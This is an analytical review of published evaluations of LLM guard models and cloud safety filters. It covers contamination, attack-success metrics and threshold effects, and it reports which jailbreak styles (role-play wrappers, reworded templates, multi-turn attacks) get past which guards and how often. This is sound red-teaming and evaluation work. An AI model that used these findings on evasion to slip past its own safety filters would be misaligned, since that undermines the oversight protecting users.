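There is some evidence that Granite Guardian's lead doesn't depend on familiar prompts. In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated more than 100,000 new test items from the rules in over 150 official policy documents, and paired unsafe items with safe ones on the same topic. Of the 19 guards they tested, an IBM model had the highest F1 in seven of 12 subject areas. The smaller IBM model's F1 ranged from 63.8 on computer code to 90.4 on finance. But Kang and colleagues had no comparable set of old prompts, so they couldn't measure how much familiarity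 helps a guard.

### Young's test of ten guard models

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts, some already published and others newly written. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing.

The published group has 1,300 prompts. It includes 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench and 700 jailbreaks from two online collections, one of them gathered by Shen and colleagues. The other 500 are harmless, mostly from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. (Young's list of sources adds up to 100 more harmless prompts than the total allows.) Young created the remaining 145 prompts for the study, and a guard was supposed to flag 135 of them. More than half of these present a request as academic research or company business.

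Each guard saw each prompt once, and a program sorted its output into "refuse" or "allow". The last row below is calculated from the mix of prompts.

| Guard model | Correct overall (95% interval) | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 85.3% (83.4–87.1) | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 82.8% (80.8–84.8) | 78.0% | 91.8% |
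| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 81.0% (78.9–83.0) | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 62.4% (59.9–64.8) | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (NVIDIA) | 60.7% (58.2–63.3) | 44.8% | 89.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 59.9% (57.4–62.5) | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 55.5% (52.9–58.0) | 49.9% | 65.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 54.7% (52.2–57.2) | 32.2% | 95.9% |
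| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 48.4% (45.9–51.0) | 21.8% | 97.3% |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | 38.0% (35.5–40.5) | 4.5% | 99.4% |
| Program that flags everything | 64.7% | 100% | 0% |

The top three are well ahead of the rest. Almost two-thirds of the prompts are harmful, so a program that flags everything would score higher than any of the other seven. This imbalance also weakens Young's conclusion that smaller guards may work better than larger ones. Llama Guard 3 1B beat the 8B version overall, but it wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless prompts, while the 8B version flagged under 3%. The order would reverse on a test with a larger share of harmless prompts.

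Young's main finding is the gap between the guards' accuracy on published prompts and on new ones, which the paper reports for nine of the guards. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of the published prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B fell from 84.8% to 46.9%, WildGuard from 87.1% to 41.5%, and Nemotron-Safety-8B from 64.8% to 24.1%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that every model does substantially worse on new attacks and that benchmark scores may be misleading because the guards trained on the test prompts.

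### How much of the drop is real

Of the 1,300 published prompts, 500 are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A program that labelled everything safe would therefore score 38.5% on the published prompts and 6.9% on the new ones, a gap of nearly 32 points, even though it treated both groups identically. Guards that rarely flag anything, such as Llama Guard 3 8B, will show a similar gap.

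Comparing only the harmful prompts is fairer. Young doesn't report these results separately for each group, but they can be estimated from the totals to within a few points. The estimates are inexact because a guard may have let through anywhere from none to all of the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard model | Reported gap, all prompts | Published harmful prompts flagged | New harmful prompts flagged |
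|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 points | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 points | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 points | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9.9 points | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

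Llama Guard 3 8B shows no clear drop, flagging about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the published and new groups. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young recommends for its small gap, flagged about half of each. A guard that flagged prompts at random would also have no gap, so a small gap is not a reason to choose a product. IBM's larger model flagged about as many of the new prompts as the 5B model and far more of the published ones.

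The drop for Qwen3Guard, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, Nemotron and ShieldGemma-2B is much too large to be explained by the mix of prompts, and it is well beyond the sampling error, which Young puts at about eight points either way for the new group. These guards did miss more of the new prompts, but the reason is harder to establish.

### Whether contamination explains it

Young treats contamination as a likely cause but concedes that the test can't prove it. The harmful goals in JailbreakBench are stated openly, while most of the new prompts put a request in a plausible professional setting, so even a guard that had never seen either set would probably do worse on the new prompts.

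Some of the labels are also debatable. According to the study's category totals, a guard was supposed to flag an ordinary safety question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. A shop might want its assistant to refuse the refund, but the message contains nothing harmful, so a content classifier that labels it safe is working correctly. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, so they applied the same standard, but their agreement doesn't show that the guards were built to apply it.

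Incorrect labels alone can't explain Qwen3Guard's result, though. Even if all 30 prompts in the borderline, customer-service and mental-health categories were harmless and Qwen3Guard had passed every one, it would still have flagged only 37% to 47% of the other 105.

A guard's measured quality also depends heavily on how the software around it handles answers it can't read. Young writes that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B allowed 12.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged 49.9%. For the remaining 38% or so, the guard presumably gave no verdict that the sorting program could recognise. If a customer's software blocked messages whenever it couldn't read the guard's answer, this model would have stopped 87.5% of the harmful prompts, but only half if the software let those messages through.

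Some answers were unreadable because the guard replied to the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young considers this especially dangerous because the guard itself may write harmful text. In a typical deployment the user never sees the guard's output, so the missing verdict is probably the bigger concern.

A guard's accuracy can also depend on the instructions it is given. Young ran five of the guards with seven instruction templates, and ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy varied from 48.6% to 69.3%. Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point, which Young takes as a sign that it understands harm in general. The result is also consistent with the suggestion that Qwen3Guard memorised the benchmarks, because it would recognise a prompt from its training equally well under any template.

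Detectors can also do worse on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones even when they have seen none of the test prompts from either. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) showed this with simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, used 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. In the standard test, the classifier trained on part of each dataset and labelled other prompts from the same datasets. In the stricter test, Fomin left a whole dataset out of the training and tested the classifier on it.

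The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in the standard test and 0.912 in the stricter one. Across the four main models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Memorised test prompts are unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard test also used prompts held back from training. The classifiers seem to have relied partly on each dataset's style. When Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, it was right 96.6% of the time.

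Fomin's figures can't be converted directly into Young's, because AUC doesn't depend on a guard's threshold. But they show that a guard can have an advantage on a dataset's unseen prompts if it was trained on other prompts from the same source. This matters for Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison in partnership with NVIDIA. One of its three datasets is WildGuardTest, from the institute that made WildGuard, and WildGuard was trained on the companion training set. Artificial Analysis avoided one weakness of Young's test, though, by running each specialised guard as its developer's documentation describes.

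For some guards, an outsider could check for contamination by searching the training data. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason step by step, lists what developers disclose about that data. WildGuard was trained on a named dataset of 86,759 examples, and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard on one of 514,617. The entry for Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is "in-house data", so only their vendors could run that search.

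When the training data is secret, a tester needs better-matched prompts. For each published prompt, the tester would write a new one on a similar topic, with the same type of jailbreak and a similar level of directness. Both sets would have the same share of harmless prompts. People would then label all the prompts under the vendor's own policy without knowing which were new.

Even careful writers might make the new prompts harder by accident. A second guard, released before the published prompts appeared, provides a check, because it can't have trained on them:

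contamination effect ≈ (F_old − F_new) for the guard under test − (F_old − F_new) for the earlier guard

Here F_old and F_new are the shares of harmful prompts that a guard flags in the published and new groups. If the share drops by 20 points for both guards, the new prompts are probably just harder. If it drops by 50 points for the guard under test and 20 for the earlier one, familiarity with the published prompts is a good explanation for the other 30 points.

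### Changes of wording

Bassani and Sanchez, who built GuardBench, later ran a test closer to this design. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), they altered 100 plainly unsafe requests in various ways and sent the original and altered versions to 13 guard models and two set-ups of a general-purpose model from Mistral.

Most of the 15 guard models did well on the original requests, and none missed more than 28%. Many did much worse after simple changes of wording. Requests with the smallest automated change, which the researchers optimised against each model separately, got past the models 44.5% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 8% for one version of Granite Guardian to 97% for Llama Guard 2. These figures cover only the guard models, and the main model behind a guard might still have refused the request.

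Bassani and Sanchez also rewrote a published jailbreak template while keeping its logic, to see whether some guards had learned the original. The attacker could pick the most effective of five versions for each request. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B missed 2% of the unsafe requests in the original template and 52% in the rewritten one. They conclude that the Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma models may have been trained on the original or something like it.

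The drop is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate rose slightly more, from 15% to 68%, although the researchers knew of no report that Meta had trained it on such attacks. The rewritten template may therefore just make harmful requests harder to detect. The guards' results on harmless requests are stronger evidence. In three of the five original versions, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B flagged at least 99% of harmless requests, so it was evidently reacting to the template in those versions.

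### What each guard is meant to catch

Llama Guard 3 8B flagged only 22% of Young's harmful prompts. When Bassani and Sanchez tested it, it flagged 99% of the plain unsafe requests, and 90% when they put those requests inside 84 jailbreak wrappers. The wrappers came from Shen and colleagues' collection, which also supplied at least half of Young's published harmful prompts.

The most likely reason for the difference is what the wrappers contained. Bassani and Sanchez put a plainly unsafe request in every one. Young used jailbreaks as people had shared them, and many of those are empty wrappers. Llama Guard compares a message's content with a moderation policy, so "safe" may be the right answer for a wrapper with no harmful request inside. When Bassani and Sanchez filled the wrappers with harmless requests, Llama Guard flagged only 8% of them, which fits this explanation. Young's 22% is therefore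 weak evidence against Llama Guard as a content filter. A buyer who wants to stop jailbreak wrappers whatever they contain should test Prompt Guard 2, Meta's separate classifier for detecting attempts to manipulate a model.

According to IBM Research, the company trained Granite Guardian to flag jailbreak attempts as well as harmful content. In the wrapper test, version 3.1 8B caught almost every unsafe request and also flagged 45% of the harmless ones. Bassani and Sanchez count those as false positives, though they acknowledge that some wrappers may be harmful in themselves. By IBM's description, flagging a harmless question inside a jailbreak wrapper could be correct, but a customer whose question is blocked may see it as an error. Testers therefore have to decide before the test whether to label each prompt by its wrapper or by the request inside it.

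Artificial Analysis notes that Google advertises ShieldGemma for four categories of harm, fewer than Artificial Analysis's own test policy covered. Low scores on a broad collection such as Young's may partly reflect harms outside those four. Similar policy differences could also affect the results in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (2026), which compares 14 guards on 79,331 samples from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and two other public datasets. A small Qwen guard caught 84.0% of the unsafe samples, which agrees with Young's finding that Alibaba's guards do well on published prompts. Larger guards from Meta and OpenAI missed up to 75%, but the categories include profanity, which those guards' policies may allow.

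*GuardNet* (2026) mistakes this kind of mismatch for memorisation, or at least doesn't rule the mismatch out. The paper reports that Protect AI's detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench's list of behaviours, and it presents the drop as evidence that the detector memorised its training data. However, Protect AI designed the detector to catch prompt injection, and the harmful half of the list consists of direct requests with no jailbreak or injection. An F1 of zero means that the detector flagged none of these requests, as one would expect from a detector that looks for manipulation. A general-purpose Mistral model with 7 billion parameters caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless requests, so the harmful ones were not hard to recognise.

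## Separating what the guardrail blocks from what the model refuses

Young scored each guard model on the labels it produced. Vendors more often quote the attack success rate (ASR) of a whole system, which combines a guardrail with a model that also refuses requests. A low ASR shows that the combination works, but the model's refusals may have stopped nearly all of the attacks that failed.

Suppose two vendors send the same 500 attack prompts to their products. Vendor A's guardrail blocks only 50 of them, and vendor B's blocks 400. Vendor A uses a cautious model that would give harmful answers to 10 of the prompts without any guardrail. Vendor B uses a permissive model that would give 300. If each guardrail catches the dangerous prompts at the same rate as the rest, the four possible combinations give these numbers of successful attacks:

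| | No guardrail | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 10 (2%) | **9 (1.8%)** | 2 (0.4%) |
| Permissive model | 300 (60%) | 270 (54%) | **60 (12%)** |

The vendors would advertise the two figures in bold. A buyer who compared 1.8% with 12% would choose guardrail A, although guardrail B leaves less than a quarter as many successful attacks in front of either model. The baseline in the first column reveals the difference:

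share of successful attacks stopped = 1 − (ASR with guardrail / ASR of model alone)

This gives 10% for guardrail A and 80% for guardrail B, whichever model is behind them. But the formula needs a model that fails reasonably often, and Claude hardly ever failed on the direct requests in zihaoliu's test.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report an even more extreme case in *SelfGrader*. They tested their own guardrail, also called SelfGrader, and its rivals in front of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Their percentages imply that only three of 2,215 attack prompts succeeded against the model with no guardrail. Two of the guardrails let every attack through and SelfGrader let none through, yet their attack success rates differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

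Qwen's results may partly reflect the choice of prompts. Zhang and colleagues write that they tailored three of the six attack sets to each target model. But Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier that reads only the prompt, passed the same 8%, 42% and 94% of prompts in those sets whether the target was Llama 3 or either Qwen model. The researchers probably reused prompts tailored to Llama 3, which would have made the attacks easier for Qwen to resist.

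### Thirteen guardrail set-ups and two models

Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail set-ups in front of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which refuses most attacks, and Vicuna 13B, an older model with much weaker safety training. Three of their nine sets of attack prompts were 1,000 jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, 315 harmful requests in Bengali and 600 multi-turn attacks. They made the other six by applying six attack methods to 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

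The researchers measured security by attack success rate (ASR) and pass-guardrail rate (PGR), efficiency by added delay and memory use, and utility by false positive rate (FPR). They measured FPR on 805 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Five of the six researchers had also helped create SelfDefend, one of the guardrails they tested.

The table shows the researchers' main results, averaged over the nine attack sets. Most of the FPRs are estimated from their normalised scores, to within about one percentage point.

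| Guardrail | ASR, Llama 3 | ASR, Vicuna | PGR, Llama 3 | PGR, Vicuna | FPR on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 62.3% | | | |
| GuardReasoner, input check | 13.5% | 15.6% | 28.0% | 27.4% | 10% |
| GuardReasoner, output check | 14.1% | 19.2% | not comparable | not comparable | 2% |
| WildGuard, input check | 14.3% | 18.5% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 12% |
| WildGuard, output check | 15.8% | 22.5% | not comparable | not comparable | 2% |
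| GradientCuff | 14.8% | 41.1% | 26.9% | 57.2% | 10% |
| SelfDefend, intent version | 15.0% | 19.9% | 36.1% | 37.2% | 9% |
| SelfDefend, direct version | 16.0% | 24.0% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 22% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% | 59.7% | 59.6% | 2% |
| Llama Guard, input check | 22.7% | 50.6% | 70.4% | 80.2% | 5% |
| Llama Guard, output check | 22.5% | 50.3% | not comparable | not comparable | 1% |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 57.0% | 95.8% | 89.3% | 0% |

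(The paper prints 64.9% for Vicuna without a guardrail, but the nine results average 62.3%.)

The table contains a real case like the invented example. Prompt Guard in front of Llama 3 has a lower ASR than WildGuard's input check in front of Vicuna (16.3% against 18.5%), even though Prompt Guard let through about 60% of the attacks and WildGuard about 35%. The problem is clearest with the Bengali requests. Prompt Guard let all 315 of them through to Llama 3, and 4.4% succeeded, the same as with no guardrail, so its vendor could truthfully have reported that more than 95% of the attacks failed even though Prompt Guard blocked none of them.

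A PGR is the better measure of an input check, but it doesn't predict how much the check will help a particular customer. Llama Guard let through 56.3% of the 1,000 online jailbreaks whether the model behind it was Vicuna or Llama 3. With Vicuna, it cut successful attacks from 474 to 194, a 59% reduction. With Llama 3, it cut them from 78 to 62, a 21% reduction. Presumably Llama 3 and Llama Guard both catch the more obvious requests, so the attacks that succeed against Llama 3 are also likely to get past Llama Guard. A customer therefore needs to measure the reduction with the model they plan to use.

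Some guardrails can't be rated separately from the model they protect. GradientCuff checks the protected model's internal calculations for signs of an attack, and its average PGR more than doubled when Vicuna replaced Llama 3 as the protected model.

Output checks need a different measure. Wang and colleagues counted a pass only if a harmful reply got through, so their PGR for an output check always equals the ASR, and the check gets credit for the model's refusals. Zhang and colleagues seem to have counted every reply that the check allowed, including refusals, which it should allow. With GuardReasoner's output check in front of Llama 3, both teams measured an ASR of 2.3% on the online jailbreaks, but Wang's team reported a PGR of 2.3% and Zhang's team reported 86.4%. The formula above avoids both problems. By that measure, GuardReasoner's output check stopped 71% of the attacks that would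 have succeeded against Llama 3 and 89% of those that would have succeeded against Vicuna. Llama Guard's output check stopped 22% and 47%, respectively.

This calculation works only when the prompts stay the same. In three of the nine attack sets, the attacker program adapted its prompts to the system's responses, so adding a guardrail also changed the attack. One of these, a multi-turn attack, succeeded 91% of the time against Llama 3 alone and 96% with Llama Guard's output check added. The increase is unlikely to mean that the guardrail made the model less safe, because the attacker program ran again with different prompts.

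The same multi-turn attack distorts the averages. With GuardReasoner checking inputs, the overall ASR was 13.5%, but this attack succeeded 92% of the time and the other eight averaged 3.7%.

### Delay, memory and the overall ranking

Most of the guardrails added no more than about half a second to a response. The slowest were GradientCuff and GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. GuardReasoner also needed the most memory, while GradientCuff and Prompt Guard added almost none to what the model already uses.

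With the same guard model, checking the output takes longer than checking the input because the check has to wait for the reply. An input check can also save time by stopping the main model from writing a reply. But output checks raised fewer false alarms. WildGuard wrongly flagged about 12% of the OR-Bench prompts as an input check and about 2% as an output check, because the replies it checked were harmless.

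No guardrail was best on all three criteria. GuardReasoner's input check had the lowest attack success rate, Prompt Guard was among the most efficient to run, and the perplexity filter, which flags statistically unlikely text, had the lowest false positive rate because it flagged hardly anything. Wang and colleagues rescaled each of five measures from 0 for the worst guardrail to 1 for the best, then averaged the results into a single score. Prompt Guard scored highest at 0.83, and GuardReasoner's input check scored lowest at 0.51.

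This overall ranking is a poor guide for buyers. By the same formula, having no guardrail would score roughly 0.67, because it adds no delay, uses no memory and never blocks a harmless prompt. That would beat seven of the 13 guardrails, including the one with the lowest ASR. The paper says that the best choice depends on the deployment, and its separate scores are more useful for making that choice.

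### Small classifiers against large guard models

More computing power may not add much protection. Zizzo and colleagues compared commercial and research defences with simple classifiers they trained themselves. The simplest, a random forest, classified prompts only by which words and punctuation marks they contained. Three others used small, older language models, including GPT-2 and Microsoft's DeBERTa.

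The main test set had 1,844 attacks and 9,543 harmless prompts, held out from the datasets used to train the simple classifiers. A second set of 376 attacks and 10,327 harmless prompts came from datasets not used in their training. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Defence | Attacks caught, main set | FPR, main set | Attacks caught, second set | FPR, second set |
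|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.8% | 0.1% | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 classifier | 85.9% | 0.3% | 75.5% | 1.2% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 96.3% | 0.4% | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 1.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 0.8% | 49.7% | 2.2% |
| Protect AI | 21.7% | 0.6% | 55.1% | 1.5% |
| Vicuna's own refusals | 63.7% | 4.8% | 45.7% | 8.8% |
| Vicuna with a NeMo-style check | 84.7% | 36% | 51.9% | 63% |

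The ranking changed with the dataset. Llama Guard 2 caught more than three times as many attacks as Protect AI on the main set but fewer on the second. IBM's own Granite Guardian caught the largest share of attacks on the second set, but its F1 score fell from 0.91 to 0.56. Part of that drop occurred because attacks made up 16% of the main set and under 4% of the second, so false alarms lowered its precision more. With unchanged error rates, its F1 would still have dropped to about 0.76.

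The last two rows show the effect of adding a guardrail prompt to the same model. Zizzo and colleagues based the guardrail on NeMo Guardrails but changed the instructions, so the result is not a test of NVIDIA's product. On the main set, the guardrail caught another 21% of the attacks and wrongly blocked another 31% of the harmless prompts. On the second set, it caught only another 6% of the attacks and blocked more than half of the harmless prompts that Vicuna had answered.

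DeBERTa's results on the second set are impressive for a classifier that needs about half a gigabyte of memory or less. Vicuna needs 26 GB, and SmoothLLM, another defence, can make up to ten extra model calls per prompt. The researchers suggest two possible explanations. If the public datasets represent real attacks well, small classifiers offer competitive protection using a fraction of the computing resources. If large guard models are better at recognising new attacks, the public datasets are too limited to show it. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because much of the second set consists of role-play jailbreaks from the same online communities as the training data. Young found that guards can do well on such prompts and still miss many newly written ones.

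The study's figure for Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety on the main set needs correcting. Zizzo and colleagues report identical results for the filter on both sets, with 58.5% of attacks caught, but those results fit only the second set. Their combined results imply that the filter caught about 20% of attacks on the main set.

### When developers test their own guardrails

Papers that introduce new guardrails soon reuse the datasets and baselines from these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues based their evaluation of SelfGrader largely on Wang and colleagues' evaluation, with mostly the same attack sets and rival products. SelfGrader has a language model grade a prompt for harmfulness and reads the probability the model gives each possible grade. When placed in front of Llama 3, it let through 2.5% of the attacks and cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 10.0% to 0.1%.

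Reusing a test makes results easier to compare, but the developers still decide which parts to emphasise. The main SelfGrader table covers six of the original nine attacks. The three adaptive ones, including the multi-turn attack that defeated nearly every guardrail, are in an appendix. SelfGrader's false positive rate averages 1.9% across four sets of harmless prompts, but two of those sets contain mathematics and coding tasks that most of the guardrails never flagged. On OR-Bench its rate was 6.3%, higher than Llama Guard's input check.

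SelfGrader also raises the attribution problem in a new form, because by default the protected model also serves as the guard. With Vicuna in both roles, it let through 55.2% of the online jailbreaks, and 25.1% succeeded. SelfDefend kept the ASR below 6% on the same prompts. Vicuna's vocabulary required a coarser grading scale, which may explain some of the difference. Customers would still be unwise to expect the Llama 3 results from a weaker model.

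A shared test set lets outsiders check one paper against another. Prompt Guard takes no input from the model behind it, so it should give the same verdicts on a fixed set of prompts whichever model that is. Wang and colleagues found that it let through 99.5% of the 600 multi-turn prompts with both of their models. Zhang and colleagues reported that it let through 0% with Llama 3, 100% with Qwen2.5, 97.6% with Qwen3.5 and 41.2% with Vicuna. They describe these prompts as fixed, so there must be an error or an unreported difference in the set-up. The 0% makes Prompt Guard, a competitor to SelfGrader, look better, so it doesn't suggest that the researchers were favouring SelfGrader.

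In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) better separated what the guardrail blocked from what the models refused. They tested their own guardrail, which compares prompts and replies with a library of known jailbreaks, on three weakly protected models so that the models' refusals would not hide the guardrail's failures. They also used the StrongREJECT scoring method to identify the attacks that had drawn harmful answers from one of the models, ChatGLM3-6B. GuardrailAgent caught 88.5% of these successful attacks, compared with 93.9% of all attacks on that model. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 64.8% of the successful attacks and 72.0% of all attacks. The figures for successful attacks are more informative because they cover only attacks that a guardrail needed to stop.

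But the choice of test attacks favored GuardrailAgent. Its library held about 2,400 prompts from JailbreakBench, Shen and colleagues' collection and another public dataset, along with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks. The test included two well-known role-play jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, and GuardrailAgent caught every one. The 30 papers included the ones that introduced four of the other attack methods in the test. On the two methods whose prompts varied most in wording, GuardrailAgent caught between 70% and 91% of the prompts.

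Looking up known attacks is a legitimate way to build a guardrail, and Chang and colleagues designed theirs to keep adding new ones. But their main result mostly measures how well the guardrail recognises attacks that its library already covers. They had the publication date of every paper, so they could have tested each attack method using only material published before it.

GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 legal and harmless prompts, which came from ChatGPT rather than a public test set. Requests such as an email to a professor about a deadline are much easier to recognize as harmless than OR-Bench prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard's input check flagged 0.4% of everyday instructions and 5.4% of OR-Bench prompts, so GuardrailAgent's false positive rate could well be several times higher on a harder set. GuardrailAgent's input check takes 6.8 seconds on average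 and its output check another 3.6 seconds, which would be a long wait for a bank's customer.

GuardrailAgent's false alarms included a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome. It had matched the request to a supposed jailbreak in its library, but that prompt was also a request for a travel itinerary. Chang and colleagues attribute such errors to cautious matching. A simpler explanation is that the public collection had mislabelled a harmless prompt as a jailbreak, and the guardrail relied on that label.

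## Cloud platforms' filters, tested by companies that sell security products

A company that rents a language model from a cloud platform can usually switch on the platform's own filters instead of buying a separate guardrail. AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer them. Much of the published evidence on how well these filters work comes from firms that sell security products to the same customers, and which gain if the built-in filters look inadequate.

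### Unit 42's three unnamed platforms

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* describes tests that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, finished before 10 March 2025. The team sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 attacks to three major cloud platforms. The harmless prompts came from four datasets of photography descriptions, encyclopedia-style questions, maths problems and Python code, plus some edge cases, such as a question about the term "kill switch". The attacks were those in a set of 300 JailbreakBench prompts that human reviewers had judged to be successful jailbreaks. The team ran the same language model on every platform, switched on all the content and attack filters, and set each filter to its strictest level.

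| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts (1,000)** | | | |
| Blocked by input filter | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Reply blocked by output filter | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Attacks (123), input filter on** | | | |
| Blocked by input filter | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (93%) |
| Reported as missed | 51 | 11 | 9 |
| Missed and answered harmfully | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Attacks (123), output filter only** | | | |
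| Refused by the model | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Harmful reply blocked | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Harmful reply let through | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Platform 2 did best overall, since it blocked nearly as many attacks as Platform 3 with far fewer false alarms. Maths problems made up 95 of Platform 3's 131 false alarms. If the four datasets supplied roughly equal numbers of prompts, Platform 3 blocked nearly two in five of the maths problems, which would make it useless for a tutoring service. Most of the attacks that got past the input filters used role-play, including 42 of the 51 that Platform 1 missed. (Platform 1's figures don't add up: 65 blocked and 51 missed leave seven attacks unaccounted for.)

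The differences look smaller when measured by the number of harmful answers. The model refused 109 of the 123 attacks by itself, so a filter could prevent harm in only 14 cases. Platform 1's input filter missed more than 40% of the attacks, but only five of those led to a harmful answer.

The output filters look better when measured against the same baseline. With the input filters on, they caught two harmful replies on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. Unit 42 describes these as very low blocking rates, but hardly any harmful replies had reached the output filters. With the input filters off, they caught between eight and 13 of the 14 harmful replies. Unit 42 is right that two of the three let a good share of harmful replies through, although 14 replies are too few for a precise rate.

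Unit 42 withheld the platforms' names to avoid prejudging particular providers, so a buyer can't use the study to choose a platform or check a provider's advertised figures. A bank that uses AWS can't tell whether its filter missed nine of the attacks or more than fifty. A provider can't dispute a result that may be a competitor's, or show that it has since fixed the problem. Buyers learn only that built-in filters differed widely in early 2025, which is a good reason to test their own.

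### How a threshold can reverse a ranking

The strictest setting may also mean something different on each platform. A typical filter scores every message and blocks those that reach a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Each threshold therefore gives a different operating point, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of harmless messages blocked (the false positive rate, or FPR). Unit 42 measured only one operating point per platform. If Platform 3's filter had been set one level less strict, it might have behaved much like Platform 2's.

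Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts to two filters, A and B, and tries two thresholds:

| Filter blocks scores of | Attacks A catches | A's false alarms | Attacks B catches | B's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 60 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.5 or more | 70 | 5 | 90 | 5 |

At the higher threshold, A catches 15 more attacks than B, and neither filter raises a false alarm. At the lower threshold, B catches 20 more attacks than A, and both raise five false alarms. A customer who can't tolerate any false alarms should buy A, and one who can accept a 5% false alarm rate should buy B.

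Both rows compare the filters at matched operating points, with thresholds set so that the two FPRs are equal. Otherwise, B's vendor could compare B at 0.5 with A at 0.9 and advertise a 30-point lead. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared Azure's and AWS's guardrails with those of their own company, Enkrypt AI, and found the same kind of trade-off: stronger security often made a product less usable.

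### NeuralTrust's comparison with AWS and Azure

In July 2026 NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company that sells guard models, reported that its jailbreak detector beat AWS Bedrock Guardrails by 18 percentage points and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety by 59, "at matched false-positive rates". It tested all three on 21,600 prompts, half of them jailbreaks, in nine languages.

NeuralTrust's detector caught more jailbreaks than AWS's and Azure's filters, but it also wrongly flagged more harmless prompts. At its main threshold of 0.85, it caught 92.0% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless prompts, or about 250 of 10,800. AWS's filter caught 74.1% at its most sensitive setting and Azure's caught 33.0%, and each wrongly flagged at most five harmless prompts.

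Azure's attack detector gives only a yes or no, and AWS's was already at its most sensitive setting, so comparing the products at similar false positive rates would require NeuralTrust to raise its own threshold. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 lowered its false positive rate only to 2.1%. Most of the false alarms evidently have very high scores, so removing nearly all of them would take a threshold above 0.95. A fair comparison would use NeuralTrust's detection rate at that higher threshold, and that rate could be well below 92%. NeuralTrust might still lead, especially against Azure, but not necessarily by 59 points.

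On toxic messages, whether NeuralTrust's detector outscored AWS's filter depended on the detector's threshold. AWS's most sensitive setting had an F1 score of 0.937, while NeuralTrust's detector scored 0.932 with its threshold at 0.95 and 0.947 with it at 0.85. At 0.95, the detector caught about 50 more toxic messages than AWS's filter and raised about 160 false alarms. At 0.85, it caught about 430 more and raised about 260 false alarms. The lower threshold had the higher F1 score partly because half the test messages were toxic, a much larger share than most customers would see.

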